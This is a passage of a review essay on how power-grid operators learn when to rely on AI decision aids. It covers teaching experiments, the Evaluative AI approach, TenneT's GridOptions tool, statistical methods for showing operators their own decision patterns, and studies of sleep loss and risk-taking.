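*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's errors or overlook what it fails to report. It finds the bias in both experts and novices. The spacecraft results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since training made one kind of error much rarer but left the other unchanged. The test took place on the same day as the training with the aid, so it does not show whether the effect would last.

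### Teaching people when to defer

The spacecraft students learned that the aid could fail, but not when. An operator also needs to know which situations the AI handles badly. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach this with a few well-chosen examples.

Their algorithm assumes that people rely on an AI out of habit, except in situations similar to an example they have studied, where they apply its lesson. It adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that would most reduce such a person's errors. If people learned this way, and each lesson held for all similar cases, the chosen set would achieve at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the error reduction possible with the best set of the same size.

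In the experiment, 150 crowdworkers answered questions about Wikipedia passages from which the researchers had removed a helpful sentence. A simulated AI was always right on some of eleven topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty participants first worked through nine examples. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and some related cases, and wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. They then answered 15 new questions with their rules on the screen. For each question, they could press a button to let the AI answer, without first seeing its answer.

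Teaching did not improve the overall result. The taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct words, and an untaught group scored 57.6. The untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the comparison may understate the effect of teaching.

Of the 50 taught participants, 25 wrote correct rules, such as "the AI is bad at soccer". The others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. Those with correct rules scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5, though people who write good rules may also be more careful readers. A third group studied examples chosen by a standard explanation method, without the related cases, and only 14 of 50 wrote correct rules.

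Participants with correct rules often did not follow them. Following the rules should have given nearly perfect answers whenever they handed a question on a familiar topic to the AI, but they scored 53 on the questions they handed over. The rules were on the screen, so participants cannot have forgotten them. Either they did not recognise that a passage belonged to the topic, or they recognised it and handed the question over anyway. An operator who meets a weakness months after learning about it, with no note on the screen, has a harder task.

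Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used software to write rules for when to rely on an AI. In one task, 25 people first looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs, with and without an AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar photographs in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model turned each group into a written rule. New participants studied these rules with examples before they started, and some also saw the matching rule beside each photograph during the task. The second task used multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-3.5, an old language model.

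| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI, after training, with live reminders | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With AI and live reminders only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Training helped with traffic lights, where people and the AI were about equally good, but the gain of 5.4 percentage points was only just statistically significant. Participants trained on groups of photographs from an older algorithm reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no training, so practice alone probably does not explain the gain. Training made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was much better than the participants and its explanations already indicated uncertainty in many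 cases.

The live reminders, the closest these experiments come to helping people recognise a known weakness during work, did not help. On the exam questions, reminders without training seemed to lower accuracy by about five points and added six seconds per question.

Such training also requires data on the mistakes people make without the AI. In simulations for the 2021 paper, learners who had been taught fell about 6 points short of the best possible rule when the algorithm had information on where they tended to be wrong, and about 13 points short when it did not. A grid company would have to record operators solving many scenarios without the AI before it could choose good examples for them.

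### Exploring explanations

In a sandbox, operators decide what to try. The nearest laboratory equivalent is an interactive explanation, which lets people change an input and see how the AI's prediction changes. Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan tested such explanations in 2021 with crowdworkers who made predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants found the AI more useful when they could interact with its explanations, but their accuracy improved little, and the researchers warned that interaction may reinforce people's biases. Operators' praise for a sandbox would therefore be weak evidence that it helps them.

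*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) studied how much evidence people require before they say yes. Its 290 participants, recruited online in Britain, saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time. There were five groups: one had no AI, one saw the AI's recommendation, one saw the recommendation with an explanation, one saw the recommendation and could explore other interpretations, and one could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Everyone did ten practice trials with feedback, then ten test trials without it.

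The researchers separated two things that accuracy mixes together. If H is the share of real themes that a person accepts and F is the share of false themes, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The first number measures how well the person tells real themes from false ones. The second is the threshold, and it falls when the person accepts themes on weaker evidence. Someone who accepts 80% of real themes and 20% of false ones has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Someone who accepts 90% and 34% has almost the same d′, but a c of −0.43.

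All five groups were about equally accurate, but a recommendation lowered people's threshold by 0.19 compared with having no AI. The threshold was still 0.21 lower when people given a recommendation could also explore other interpretations. People who explored without a recommendation had nearly the same threshold as people with no AI, but they took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given a plain recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but the recommendation shifted their threshold just as much.

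A sandbox that opens with the AI's proposal on the screen may therefore leave the operator as easy to persuade as before. Hiding the proposal until the operator has tested an idea could help, although the earlier experiments found that people who decide first can cling to their own answer.

### Evaluative AI

Tim Miller, one of the two researchers behind the word experiment, had earlier proposed a system that makes no recommendation. He described this approach, Evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person chooses which to examine. The system then gives the evidence for and against that option, or compares it with another.

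If the operator of the congested line is considering redispatch, the system might report that it would keep the line below its limit even if the northern line failed, but would cost €9,000 and take fifteen minutes to work. The operator could then request the same assessment of switching at substation A. According to Kornowicz, who later tested the idea, Miller meant it for important but infrequent decisions. That fits planning tomorrow's grid better than handling a dozen overloads in an hour.

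*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two of the first experiments comparing an approach in which people weigh evidence for each option with recommendations plus explanations, and with explanations alone. Participants sorted houses into three price bands using six facts about each. Those who weighed evidence for each option were more accurate than those who received recommendations. They also followed wrong advice less often, but rejected right advice slightly more often.

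Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found that Evaluative AI, which shows evidence for and against only when the user clicks a button, did not significantly improve people's estimates. Participants in this preregistered online experiment read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income. They were paid £3 and could earn up to £6 more for good estimates. Kornowicz randomly assigned them to no AI, a recommendation, evidence for and against, both together, or Evaluative AI. Participants made only superficial use of the evidence.

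The two studies differ in several ways, including one that matters particularly for sandboxes: the house-price task showed people the basic evidence from the start, while the income task required them to ask for it. A sandbox also works only if operators choose to open it, and the income task suggests that many may not, even when accuracy is rewarded.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, also reports mixed results for other designs meant to improve people's reliance on AI. It notes that studies often fail to relate their measures to users' expertise or the difficulty of the task. Results from crowdworkers estimating incomes could therefore overstate or understate the benefit to grid operators.

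### GridOptions at TenneT

GridOptions uses Evaluative AI in a real control room. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes its first version, which covered nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with little spare capacity. It works out switching schedules for the next day in the evening. Each schedule specifies how the substations are connected at every time step.

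The program first estimates the power flows for every permitted combination of connections, including the flows if any one element failed. It discards unsafe combinations and favours those that stay safe for many hours. It then joins the remaining combinations into schedules that serve five goals: low loading in normal operation, low loading after a failure, few switching times, simple connections and small changes at each switch. Because these goals conflict, the program gives them random weights, finds the best schedules for those weights, and repeats the search with new weights.

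That produces far too many schedules to read, and many are nearly identical, so the program groups them by the substations they use and keeps a few good ones from each group, about 20 to 30 a day. It then recalculates these in the simulator that operators already use. None of these steps uses a model trained on data. The tool's limitations come mainly from the forecasts and from what the developers left out, such as redispatch.

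Calculating 20 to 30 new schedules every evening took too long, and operators had to understand each unfamiliar schedule thoroughly before they could use it. In its first deployment, the tool therefore used a fixed shortlist and recalculated only the schedules' effects under each day's forecast. The developers planned to update the list only occasionally, for example once a month, after going through new schedules with the operators. Operators see less variety this way, but they can learn when a schedule works by seeing it under thirty different forecasts.

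Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple schedules can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. They also say the schedules significantly improve on the strategies operators often consider, but give no figure. Both results are about the schedules, so they don't show whether operators choose better with the tool than without it.

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied all eight of the tool's users, senior operators at TenneT, in the control room. Recordings of three of them showed a regular routine. They looked at the default schedule, found the overloaded hours and lines, opened the alternatives, picked the best one and inspected it in the same way. Finally, they opened a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching actions, though they sometimes skipped this step because they already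 knew the actions.

All eight completed a guided exercise with 11 small tasks, and four had no trouble. They averaged 90 out of 100 for success and 69 for trust in AI tools. Only the three recorded operators rated workload (0 out of 100) and usability (92). The researchers had picked two of these three because they did very well in the exercise, so these ratings may make the tool look better than it is.

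The evaluation showed that operators can use GridOptions and find it easy. It included no case in which the tool's options were poor, so it did not show whether operators would notice a bad schedule. No measurements yet support the claim that the format reduces over-reliance and under-reliance.

GridOptions does not yet let operators test their own remedies, though its developers list this as a possible extension. Until they add it, research on GridOptions can show how operators compare prepared options, but not what they would learn by testing an AI freely.

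### Free or guided exploration?

Operators who explore a sandbox freely can easily miss serious failures. Suppose an agent has a serious weakness that appears in one situation in 200. An operator who tests 60 random situations has about a 26% chance of seeing it at least once, and at two minutes each the tests take two hours. Real operators would not choose at random and would probably try the cases that already worry them. This helps if the agent tends to fail in those cases, but not if it fails in situations that look ordinary.

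A run of successful tests can also leave operators too confident. The spacecraft students who trained with a flawless aid were in a similar position to operators whose sandbox tests find no faults, and most of them missed the first failure despite the warning. Practice and a warning together gave them little protection, but the experiment had no group without practice, so it cannot show whether flawless practice made them worse.

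Guided exploration takes operators straight to known weaknesses. The 2021 teaching experiment covered nine topics in about ten extra minutes, judging by the time the researchers paid for. The guidance also has to be good, because half of the participants drew the wrong lesson even from well-chosen examples. An instructor who discusses each case with the operator might do better than examples shown to crowdworkers on a screen.

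But a guided programme contains only failures that somebody has already found. Operators know things that engineers do not, and can explain them when asked. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) asked operators whether they would switch to proposed grid configurations and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into constraints for the software. Correcting the software is often a better use of a discovered weakness than training operators, since it does not depend on every operator remembering the flaw.

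It therefore makes sense to start with guided cases, then leave time for free exploration and add whatever operators find to the guided set. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same AI. Researchers could build a known weakness into a grid agent, then give one group of operators prepared scenarios and let another explore freely for the same length of time. A month later, they could include the weakness in ordinary simulator shifts without telling the operators, and count who noticed. They could also ask operators before those shifts what they remembered, to see at which of the four steps the knowledge was lost.

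Every update to the AI can make such knowledge wrong. If retraining fixes the AI's weakness when two lines are out for maintenance, an operator who remembers that weakness will reject good advice. Retraining can also create weaknesses that operators haven't seen. Engineers could run the old and new versions on the same 500 stored scenarios and have operators study only those where the advice changed. If the advice changed in 30 scenarios, reviewing them at two minutes each would take an hour. Operators could start with the cases where the new advice is worse.

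## How can a system find and show an operator's own decision patterns?

Operators can use a sandbox to study the AI and the network, and mirroring to study their own behaviour. Leyli-abadi and colleagues define mirroring as AI reflecting individual patterns in people's behaviour to make them aware of their own "biases and variabilities in decision-making". A biased operator consistently favours one kind of decision, while a variable operator handles the same problem differently on different days. Variability is easier to establish because it is possible to see that two decisions differ without knowing the right answer.

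*Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) explains why operators might need help seeing their own decision patterns. People notice biases in others but often miss their own, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. They search their own thoughts for signs of bias, although biases mostly work outside awareness. They also assume that they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. The example of an operator who takes more risk at the end of a shift also comes from this paper, which uses it only as an illustration and not as evidence that tiredness has this effect.

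### What operators would see

Hamouche and colleagues label 14 of their proposed functions as mirroring. The table lists nine of them. The last column, which is partly inferred from their descriptions, shows what each function compares the operator with.

| Function | What the operator sees | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention map | Where they looked on the screen | The cues in the network |
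| Perception check | Which cues they noticed | The cues the AI detected |
| Priority check | The order in which they ranked problems | The AI's order |
| Data-reality probe | How they assume parts of the network depend on each other | Network data |
| Projection error | How optimistic or pessimistic their predictions were | What happened |
| Decision levers | Which indicators and recommendations they used or ignored | Everything that was available |
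| Decision replay | The moments when they traded one goal for another, such as efficiency for resilience | Nothing; the operator reflects on the reasons |
| Decision tendencies | Systematic priority for one or a few classes of service | Not stated |
| Peer strategies | Colleagues' successful decisions in similar situations | Colleagues |

A difference in the last column is not always the operator's mistake. If the operator and the AI rank two overloads differently, the AI may be wrong. A train dispatcher who always lets long-distance trains go first may be following company policy.

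The functions also need different data. An attention map requires an eye tracker, and it doesn't show whether operators understood what they looked at. In the spacecraft experiment, some students looked at every reading they needed and still carried out the wrong repair. Measuring projection errors requires operators to state a prediction before they act, which takes a few seconds each time. A dispatcher's habit of giving certain trains priority shows up in ordinary dispatching records.

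Mirroring seems to be the least developed of the three features. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, the project's official report on its work up to September 2025, lists what-if displays, uncertainty estimates and 62 performance measures, but no tool that shows operators their own patterns. Hamouche and colleagues also give no statistical method for finding these patterns. The method below uses standard statistics, and all its numbers are invented.

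### Recording decisions with their context

To find out whether an operator accepts smaller safety margins late in a shift, a grid company first has to define a "low-margin option", for example a remedy that would leave a line above 95% of its limit if another line failed. It then has to find the decisions in which the operator could have chosen a safer remedy, because a low margin is not evidence of the operator's own tendencies when no safer remedy was available.

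For each of these decisions, the system should record the available remedies, their costs, the forecast at that moment and the time left to act, because the chosen action alone doesn't show what trade-off the operator made. Mussi and colleagues describe how grid operators weigh the likelihood of an event against the harm it would do, train dispatchers weigh one train's punctuality against another's, and air traffic supervisors weigh capacity against safety.

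The record should also include the AI's recommendation, because if the AI proposes low-margin remedies more often at night and the operator accepts them, the pattern comes partly from the AI. Decisions to wait should be recorded as well, since an operator who leaves an overload alone for ten minutes has accepted a risk.

Some of this recording may happen anyway. In the air traffic case that Mussi and colleagues describe, the AI learns from logged interactions with supervisors. Using the same log to assess the supervisors raises privacy questions that may not arise when it is used only to train the AI.

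### When does a pattern count as a bias?

An operator who picks the low-margin option twice as often as colleagues shows a pattern, but calling it a bias requires a standard for what the operator should have done.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observation alone cannot supply this standard. A person's behaviour depends on what the person wants and how well the person plans to get it, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour equally well. The operator with low margins may care mainly about cost and choose well, or care mainly about security and choose badly. Favouring the simplest explanation cannot separate the true combination from others that would lead to very poor decisions, so somebody has to add an assumption about what counts as good.

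AI4REALNET could run into this problem with its own tools. According to CORDIS, the project also works on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's preferences from their behavior. If a log shows an operator accepting low margins late at night, a program using this method could infer that the operator prefers low margins at that hour and learn to recommend them. A mirroring program could report the same pattern as a bias. The log alone would not be enough to determine which interpretation is right.

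Studies of other professions have used assumptions to separate differences in skill from differences in preferences. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020), on doctors' prescribing, describes two earlier examples. A study of bail decisions assumed that judges were equally good at predicting risk and differed only in leniency. A study of caesarean sections assumed that doctors wanted the same thing and differed only in skill. The prescribing paper allows both skill and preferences to vary. In a control room, an operator who misjudges forecasts may need training, while one who reads them correctly but puts more weight on cost may need a conversation about company policy.

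Measures of accuracy can miss such preferences. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) tested predictions for 724 patients. Predictions that used physicians' judgement had an average squared error of 0.136, which was not significantly lower than the 0.144 from giving the same prediction to all patients whom the algorithm could not tell apart. But the paper points out that physicians probably also have other aims, such as avoiding false positives. Similarly, an operator who often prepares for failures that never happen may look inaccurate, but may be right to prepare if a blackout would do serious harm.

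The choice of data can also favour the algorithm. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) calls it "a rigged game" to compare decision-makers by their average score on recorded data. If predictions can use only that data, the best possible method is a statistical rule based on how often the outcome occurred in cases with the same data. Operators also use information that nobody records, such as a phone call from a repair crew. A system that compares their decisions with the statistical rule could count a good decision based on that call as a deviation.

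It is better to judge decisions against a written rule than by their outcomes, because luck has a large influence on individual outcomes. If a low-margin choice leads to an overload one time in 50, an operator who makes nine such choices has an 83% chance of seeing no overload. The rule could be that operators should keep a 5% reserve unless it costs more than €20,000. Operators can challenge the rule before anyone measures them against it, and engineers can apply it using only what the operator knew at the time.

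### Modelling one person's choices

With a standard in place, a statistician can estimate how an operator's choices change during a shift. A common model for yes-or-no choices is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ + bᵢ × h + c × d.

Here p is the chance that operator i takes the low-margin option, h is the number of hours on shift and d is the difficulty of the problem. aᵢ is the operator's general tendency to take that option, bᵢ is how much this tendency changes with each hour, and c is the effect of difficulty, which is the same for everyone in this simple version. If bᵢ is 0.1, an operator who takes the low-margin option in 10% of cases at the start of a shift takes it in about 23% of equally difficult cases ten hours later.

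The model assumes a steady change, but an operator could be most careless just after a meal or around four in the morning. With enough data, the statistician could estimate each part of the shift separately, but most operators would have only a few decisions in each part.

### 200 decisions are not enough

A few hundred cases can reveal little, as a simpler comparison of late and earlier decisions shows. Suppose an operator made 200 decisions in which both a low-margin remedy and a safer one were available.

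| | Decisions | Low-margin option chosen | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last three hours of the shift | 40 | 9 | 22.5% |
| Earlier | 160 | 19 | 11.9% |

The operator took the low-margin option almost twice as often late in the shift, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is

√(0.225 × 0.775 / 40 + 0.119 × 0.881 / 160) ≈ 0.071,

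or 7.1 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from −3.3 to 24.5 points. The data are compatible with a large increase in risk-taking, no change, or a slight decrease. They do not show that this operator takes more risk late in a shift, and they do not rule it out.

The 40 late decisions cause most of the uncertainty. If the operator had taken the low-margin option five times instead of nine, the two shares would have been almost equal.

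If the true difference is about 11 points, a test on 200 decisions has about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The measured difference would have to be about 14 points or more to be statistically significant. A company that shows operators only significant results would therefore tend to exaggerate the effects it reports.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a fifth of decisions still falling late in the shift, the company needs

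(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.225 × 0.775 / 0.2 + 0.119 × 0.881 / 0.8) / 0.106² ≈ 700

decisions, about 140 of them late. If the true difference were 5 points, it would need roughly 2,600.

At three such decisions per shift and 150 shifts a year, an operator takes more than eighteen months to make 700. By then the company will probably have retrained the AI and may have built new lines. The calculation also treats every decision as independent, although an operator makes all the decisions in a shift in the same weather and after the same night's sleep. If decisions within a shift have a correlation of 0.2, the company would need about 980 of them.

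Other patterns, such as errors in predicting line load, need far less data. Suppose an operator predicts the load on a line 25 times, and the predictions are on average 4 percentage points too low, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error is 6 / √25 = 1.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 6.4. A few weeks of predictions are enough to show that this operator is too optimistic. The system can also check each prediction against the load that the meters later record, as long as nobody takes an action in between that the operator did not expect. Hamouche and colleagues propose functions for both projection errors and fatigue, and projection errors are therefore the better place to start.

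### Borrowing information from colleagues

A company does not have to judge each operator from that person's data alone. Partial pooling combines an operator's own result with the average of the group:

estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × group average, with w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

The standard error s measures how noisy the operator's own result is, and τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between operators. The operator's own result gets less weight when it is noisier.

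Suppose operators on average take the low-margin option 2 points more often late in a shift, and τ is 4 points. For the operator with 200 decisions, s is 7.1 points and w is 16 / (16 + 50) = 0.24. The estimate is 0.24 × 10.6 + 0.76 × 2, or about 4 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 11. If 700 decisions gave the same shares, w would rise to 0.53 and the estimate to 6.6 points.

Partial pooling prevents many false reports about operators' patterns, but it makes unusual operators look more typical than they are. If an operator's risk-taking really increases by 11 points, the system would at first report an increase of only 4. Partial pooling also needs a reasonably large group. A control room with eight operators provides little information about τ, so the company may have to combine data from several sites, where operators face different networks and rules.

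The pooled estimate also helps when a system searches for many patterns at once. If it tests separately for 20 patterns in an operator who has none of them, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. Patterns the company named in advance deserve more confidence than those a program found by searching the log.

Whatever method the company uses, it should show the operator how uncertain the result is. An accurate message about the 200 decisions would be "You took the low-margin option more often late in your shifts, but this could be chance." It would be inaccurate to say "Your risk-taking doubles when you are tired", because the data do not establish the increase and tiredness was not measured.

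### Night shifts bring different problems

Even 700 decisions would not show that tiredness causes the difference. At night there may be more wind power, fewer running power plants and fewer colleagues to consult, and any of these could make low-margin remedies more attractive. Here are the same 200 decisions, divided by grid load.

| | Late in the shift | Earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavily loaded grid | 9 of 36 (25%) | 19 of 76 (25%) |
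| Lightly loaded grid | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 84 (0%) |

The operator behaves the same way late and early when the problems are comparable. The overall difference arose because the grid was heavily loaded for 90% of the late decisions, compared with 48% of the earlier ones. A system that ignored grid load would warn the operator to be more careful when tired, even though the operator's choices varied with the state of the grid.

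Including difficulty in the model helps only if the company can measure it. Difficulty should describe the problem before the operator acts, but the operator's earlier decisions can contribute to that problem. For example, if an operator repeatedly postpones redispatch in the afternoon, the evening grid will be more heavily loaded. A model that adjusts for the evening load will then hide some of the effect of postponing.

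The effects of time of day and hours on shift are also hard to separate. If every night shift runs from seven to seven, the eleventh hour always falls between five and six in the morning. Day-shift data can help, but operators face different problems during the day. Shifts that start at different times would make the two effects easier to separate.

A sandbox offers a better test. Engineers could prepare two sets of equally difficult cases and have each operator solve one set early in a shift and the other late, in random order, so that differences in the mix of problems could not explain the result. Operators may take more risks in a simulation than on the real grid, but this matters less if they do so equally at both times. Making half of the decisions late ones would also reduce the number needed to detect the 11-point difference from about 700 to 390.

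### Showing the pattern to the operator

A system can give feedback while the operator is deciding. At 04:40, for example, it might show a message that the operator tends to accept smaller margins at this hour. The message can still change the decision, but reading it takes time when the operator may have only two minutes to decide, and it adds to the other alerts.

The message would also often be irrelevant to the choice that triggered it. Suppose the late-shift effect in the example is real and the system sends the message whenever the operator chooses a low margin late in a shift. At the usual rate of 11.9%, the operator would have made almost five of the nine low-margin choices anyway, so about half of the messages would concern choices that the late hour did not cause.

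After the shift, operators have time to think and can discuss a case with a colleague. But Mussi and colleagues argue in their position paper that feedback has to be timely to motivate people, and compare late feedback to telling a long jumper their average distance once a year. Timely feedback is hard to give on a pattern that takes eighteen months to establish. A company could show prediction errors soon after each event and leave patterns that take longer to establish for an occasional review.

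An operator can't tell what to do differently from a number such as "11 points more often, with a range from −3 to 24.5". A replayed case is easier to learn from. Hamouche and colleagues suggest accompanying feedback with questions such as "Which network indicators led you to expect this outcome?" The replay should stop before the outcome appears, because people who know that a line tripped tend to think they should have foreseen it.

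Vivid cases can also mislead. If the system replays an operator's three worst late-night decisions, the operator will probably see a pattern even if none exists. It would be fairer to show each decision beside a similar one from earlier in a shift. If there is no similar earlier decision, the company has little evidence that the late hour made the decision worse.

Comparing operators with their colleagues can reveal habits that have been stable for years and so don't show up when operators are compared with their own past. But it can also make the majority's habit the standard. If everyone else on the team underestimates coastal wind, the one operator who estimates it correctly will look pessimistic.

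Rankings are particularly unreliable. Suppose ten operators each make 40 late-shift decisions, all with the same true rate of low-margin choices, 15%. Chance alone would typically put the highest observed rate near 24% and the lowest near 6%. A league table would then make one operator appear to take four times as much risk as another.

Hamouche and colleagues propose a gentler form of feedback, which shows operators strategies that worked for others in comparable situations. But risky strategies also work most of the time, so the system should select strategies based on whether they are safe in simulations under several forecasts, as well as whether they worked. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of these forms of feedback changes what operators do.

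### The objection from mission control

Some researchers doubt that looking for biases is the right way to study skilled people. They work in naturalistic decision making, the study of how experts decide in real settings with little time and incomplete information. They argue that a mental shortcut may look like an error in a laboratory but work well in the environment where the expert learned it.

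Baigelenov, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?*, apply this view to mission control for the International Space Station. Each flight controller there watches four to six screens of data. Advisory board members for a NASA-funded project suggested looking for biases and ways to reduce them, but the researchers studied the controllers' strategies instead.

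Baigelenov and colleagues found that controllers never seemed to rely too heavily on one chart or data point. The controllers checked their ideas against procedures, diagrams, their knowledge of the systems and what colleagues told them, and often began investigating on a hunch. The researchers conclude that a chart is very unlikely to lead to a biased decision in this setting. They also argue that when experts depart from a formal standard, the standard may be what needs correcting.

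Their evidence for the first conclusion is weak because they did not measure biases. They call the scenario "somewhat speculative" and say it has not been empirically validated. They note that the station has flown continuously for more than 20 years and that biases have not been a major concern. But a team can catch many individual errors before they do harm, and a grid operator who has two minutes to choose a remedy at night has fewer chances to consult anyone.

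The objection applies more strongly to some mirroring functions, such as attention maps. In *Visualization Was Here* (Parsons, 2025), which draws on the same research programme, controllers describe sweeping their eyes across the displays in a regular rhythm to catch small deviations. They develop personal scan paths over the years, rearrange their screens and sometimes mark risk zones with tape. An attention map that compares a controller's scan path with a colleague's would show a difference, but both paths may work equally well. The map would also miss anything the controller learned by listening.

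Teamwork makes it harder to attribute a decision to one person. *Complex Collaborative Problem-Solving Processes in Mission Control* reports interviews with seven mission-control professionals about a recent complex problem, focusing on how staff share information to reach a common understanding. If a grid operator switches a line after talking to a supervisor and a neighbouring control room, the log may still record the decision as the operator's alone. A mirroring system should mark such decisions as joint or leave them out.

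### Measuring inconsistency without calling it bias

Designers can avoid much of the dispute about standards by measuring consistency. Suppose an operator sees 20 past situations in a sandbox, then the same 20 a month later with the substations renamed. If the operator chooses a different remedy in six of them, the change is clear without anyone having to decide which remedies were right. The operator can then work out whether the choices changed because of a new insight, because the remedies were almost equally good, or for no good reason.

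The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index scores a person's judgements by dividing how much they differ between cases by how much they differ when the same case comes up again. It includes differences between cases because someone who rates every overload as "medium risk" is perfectly consistent but fails to distinguish more serious overloads from less serious ones. In realistic air traffic simulations, controllers with higher scores made fewer errors in keeping aircraft apart.

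However, a high score does not prove expertise. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. A person can distinguish cases clearly and repeatedly using the wrong cue, for example by judging every overload by its size and ignoring how fast it is growing.

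A consistency test would therefore miss an operator who takes too much risk in the same way every time. It would also miss a late-shift pattern if the operator saw each case at the same hour both times. Showing each case once early and once late in a shift would reveal whether the operator accepts lower margins later on. The company would still need its written rule to judge whether the early or the late choices were better.

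## Does feedback on personal patterns change decisions, including tired ones?

The standard example of mirroring is an operator who takes more risk at the end of a shift. Feedback on this pattern can help only if tiredness makes that operator take more risk and if seeing the pattern changes what the operator does next. Researchers have studied these two effects separately, mostly with students. No one seems to have published an experiment in which control-room operators saw their own decision patterns and researchers then measured their decisions.

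### Does sleep loss make people take more risk?

Many laboratory studies use the Balloon Analog Risk Task, in which a participant inflates a virtual balloon. A bigger balloon is worth more money, but the participant gets nothing if it bursts before they cash it in. People who pump more take more risk.

Killgore, Grugle and colleagues (2008), in *Restoration of Risk-Propensity During Sleep Deprivation*, kept 54 healthy adults awake for 44 hours, gave them a stimulant or a placebo, and tested them two hours later. The 14 people on placebo took 32% less risk on the balloon task than when they were rested. *Caffeine protects against increased risk-taking propensity during severe sleep deprivation* (2011) reports the opposite result in a study that kept 25 participants awake for 75 hours. At 51 hours their risk-taking had not changed significantly, but by 75 hours the 13 who had no caffeine were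 bursting more balloons than at the start.

No grid operator works for 75 hours straight. William Killgore, who ran several of these studies, told the American Academy of Sleep Medicine that most people will never experience such effects. But he pointed to an earlier study in which people who slept three hours a night for a week took more and more risk on the same task.

Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues used gambles with wins and losses instead of balloons. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Sleep deprivation leads to risky decisions, study finds* (2011), their 29 participants, aged 22 on average, avoided very large losses when rested. When sleep-deprived, they paid more attention to possible gains and less to losses.

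Reviews also report mixed results. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) covered 25 studies with 2,276 participants. Nine studies found riskier choices, and six found no significant effect on decisions. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites another review in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep loss to riskier decisions. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback are resistant to two nights of experimental sleep restriction* warns that such counts may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. It found that two nights of shortened sleep, a more ordinary loss than most experiments impose, did not change how much people gambled. *Limited change in adolescent value-based risk choices following acute sleep restriction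 and caffeine* reports a similar result for teenagers.

An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. In *Gender Differences in Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risk and Inequality Aversion*, Ferrara, Bottasso and colleagues (2015) tested 16 male and 16 female students with and without a night's sleep. According to a summary by Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues, the men made riskier choices after the sleepless night, while the women made safer ones.

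Few of these studies involve trained professionals. In *Ad libitum caffeine consumption, cognitive performance, and sleep in special forces soldiers*, soldiers on a 96-hour combat exercise scored about 61 on a danger-seeking questionnaire after 50 hours, compared with 43 at the start. They rated themselves, and being in the middle of a combat exercise could raise the score even without sleep loss.

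### Erratic choices can look like risk-taking

Tiredness can also make people slower or less consistent without changing how much risk they are willing to take. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol in young healthy adults*, the average reaction time of 23 people rose from 286 to 316 milliseconds after sleep loss. In a test of risk-taking, they pumped and burst about as many balloons as before. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* found that people changed how they chose but not how they felt about uncertainty or losses. *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025) reanalysed older data and found that sleep-deprived people responded less to differences in value between options and chose more erratically.

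Erratic choices can easily pass for risk-taking in an operator's log. Suppose a rested operator picks the low-margin remedy in 12% of cases. When tired, the operator decides as usual four times out of five and picks at random between two remedies the fifth time. The share of low-margin choices rises to

0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 50% = 19.6%.

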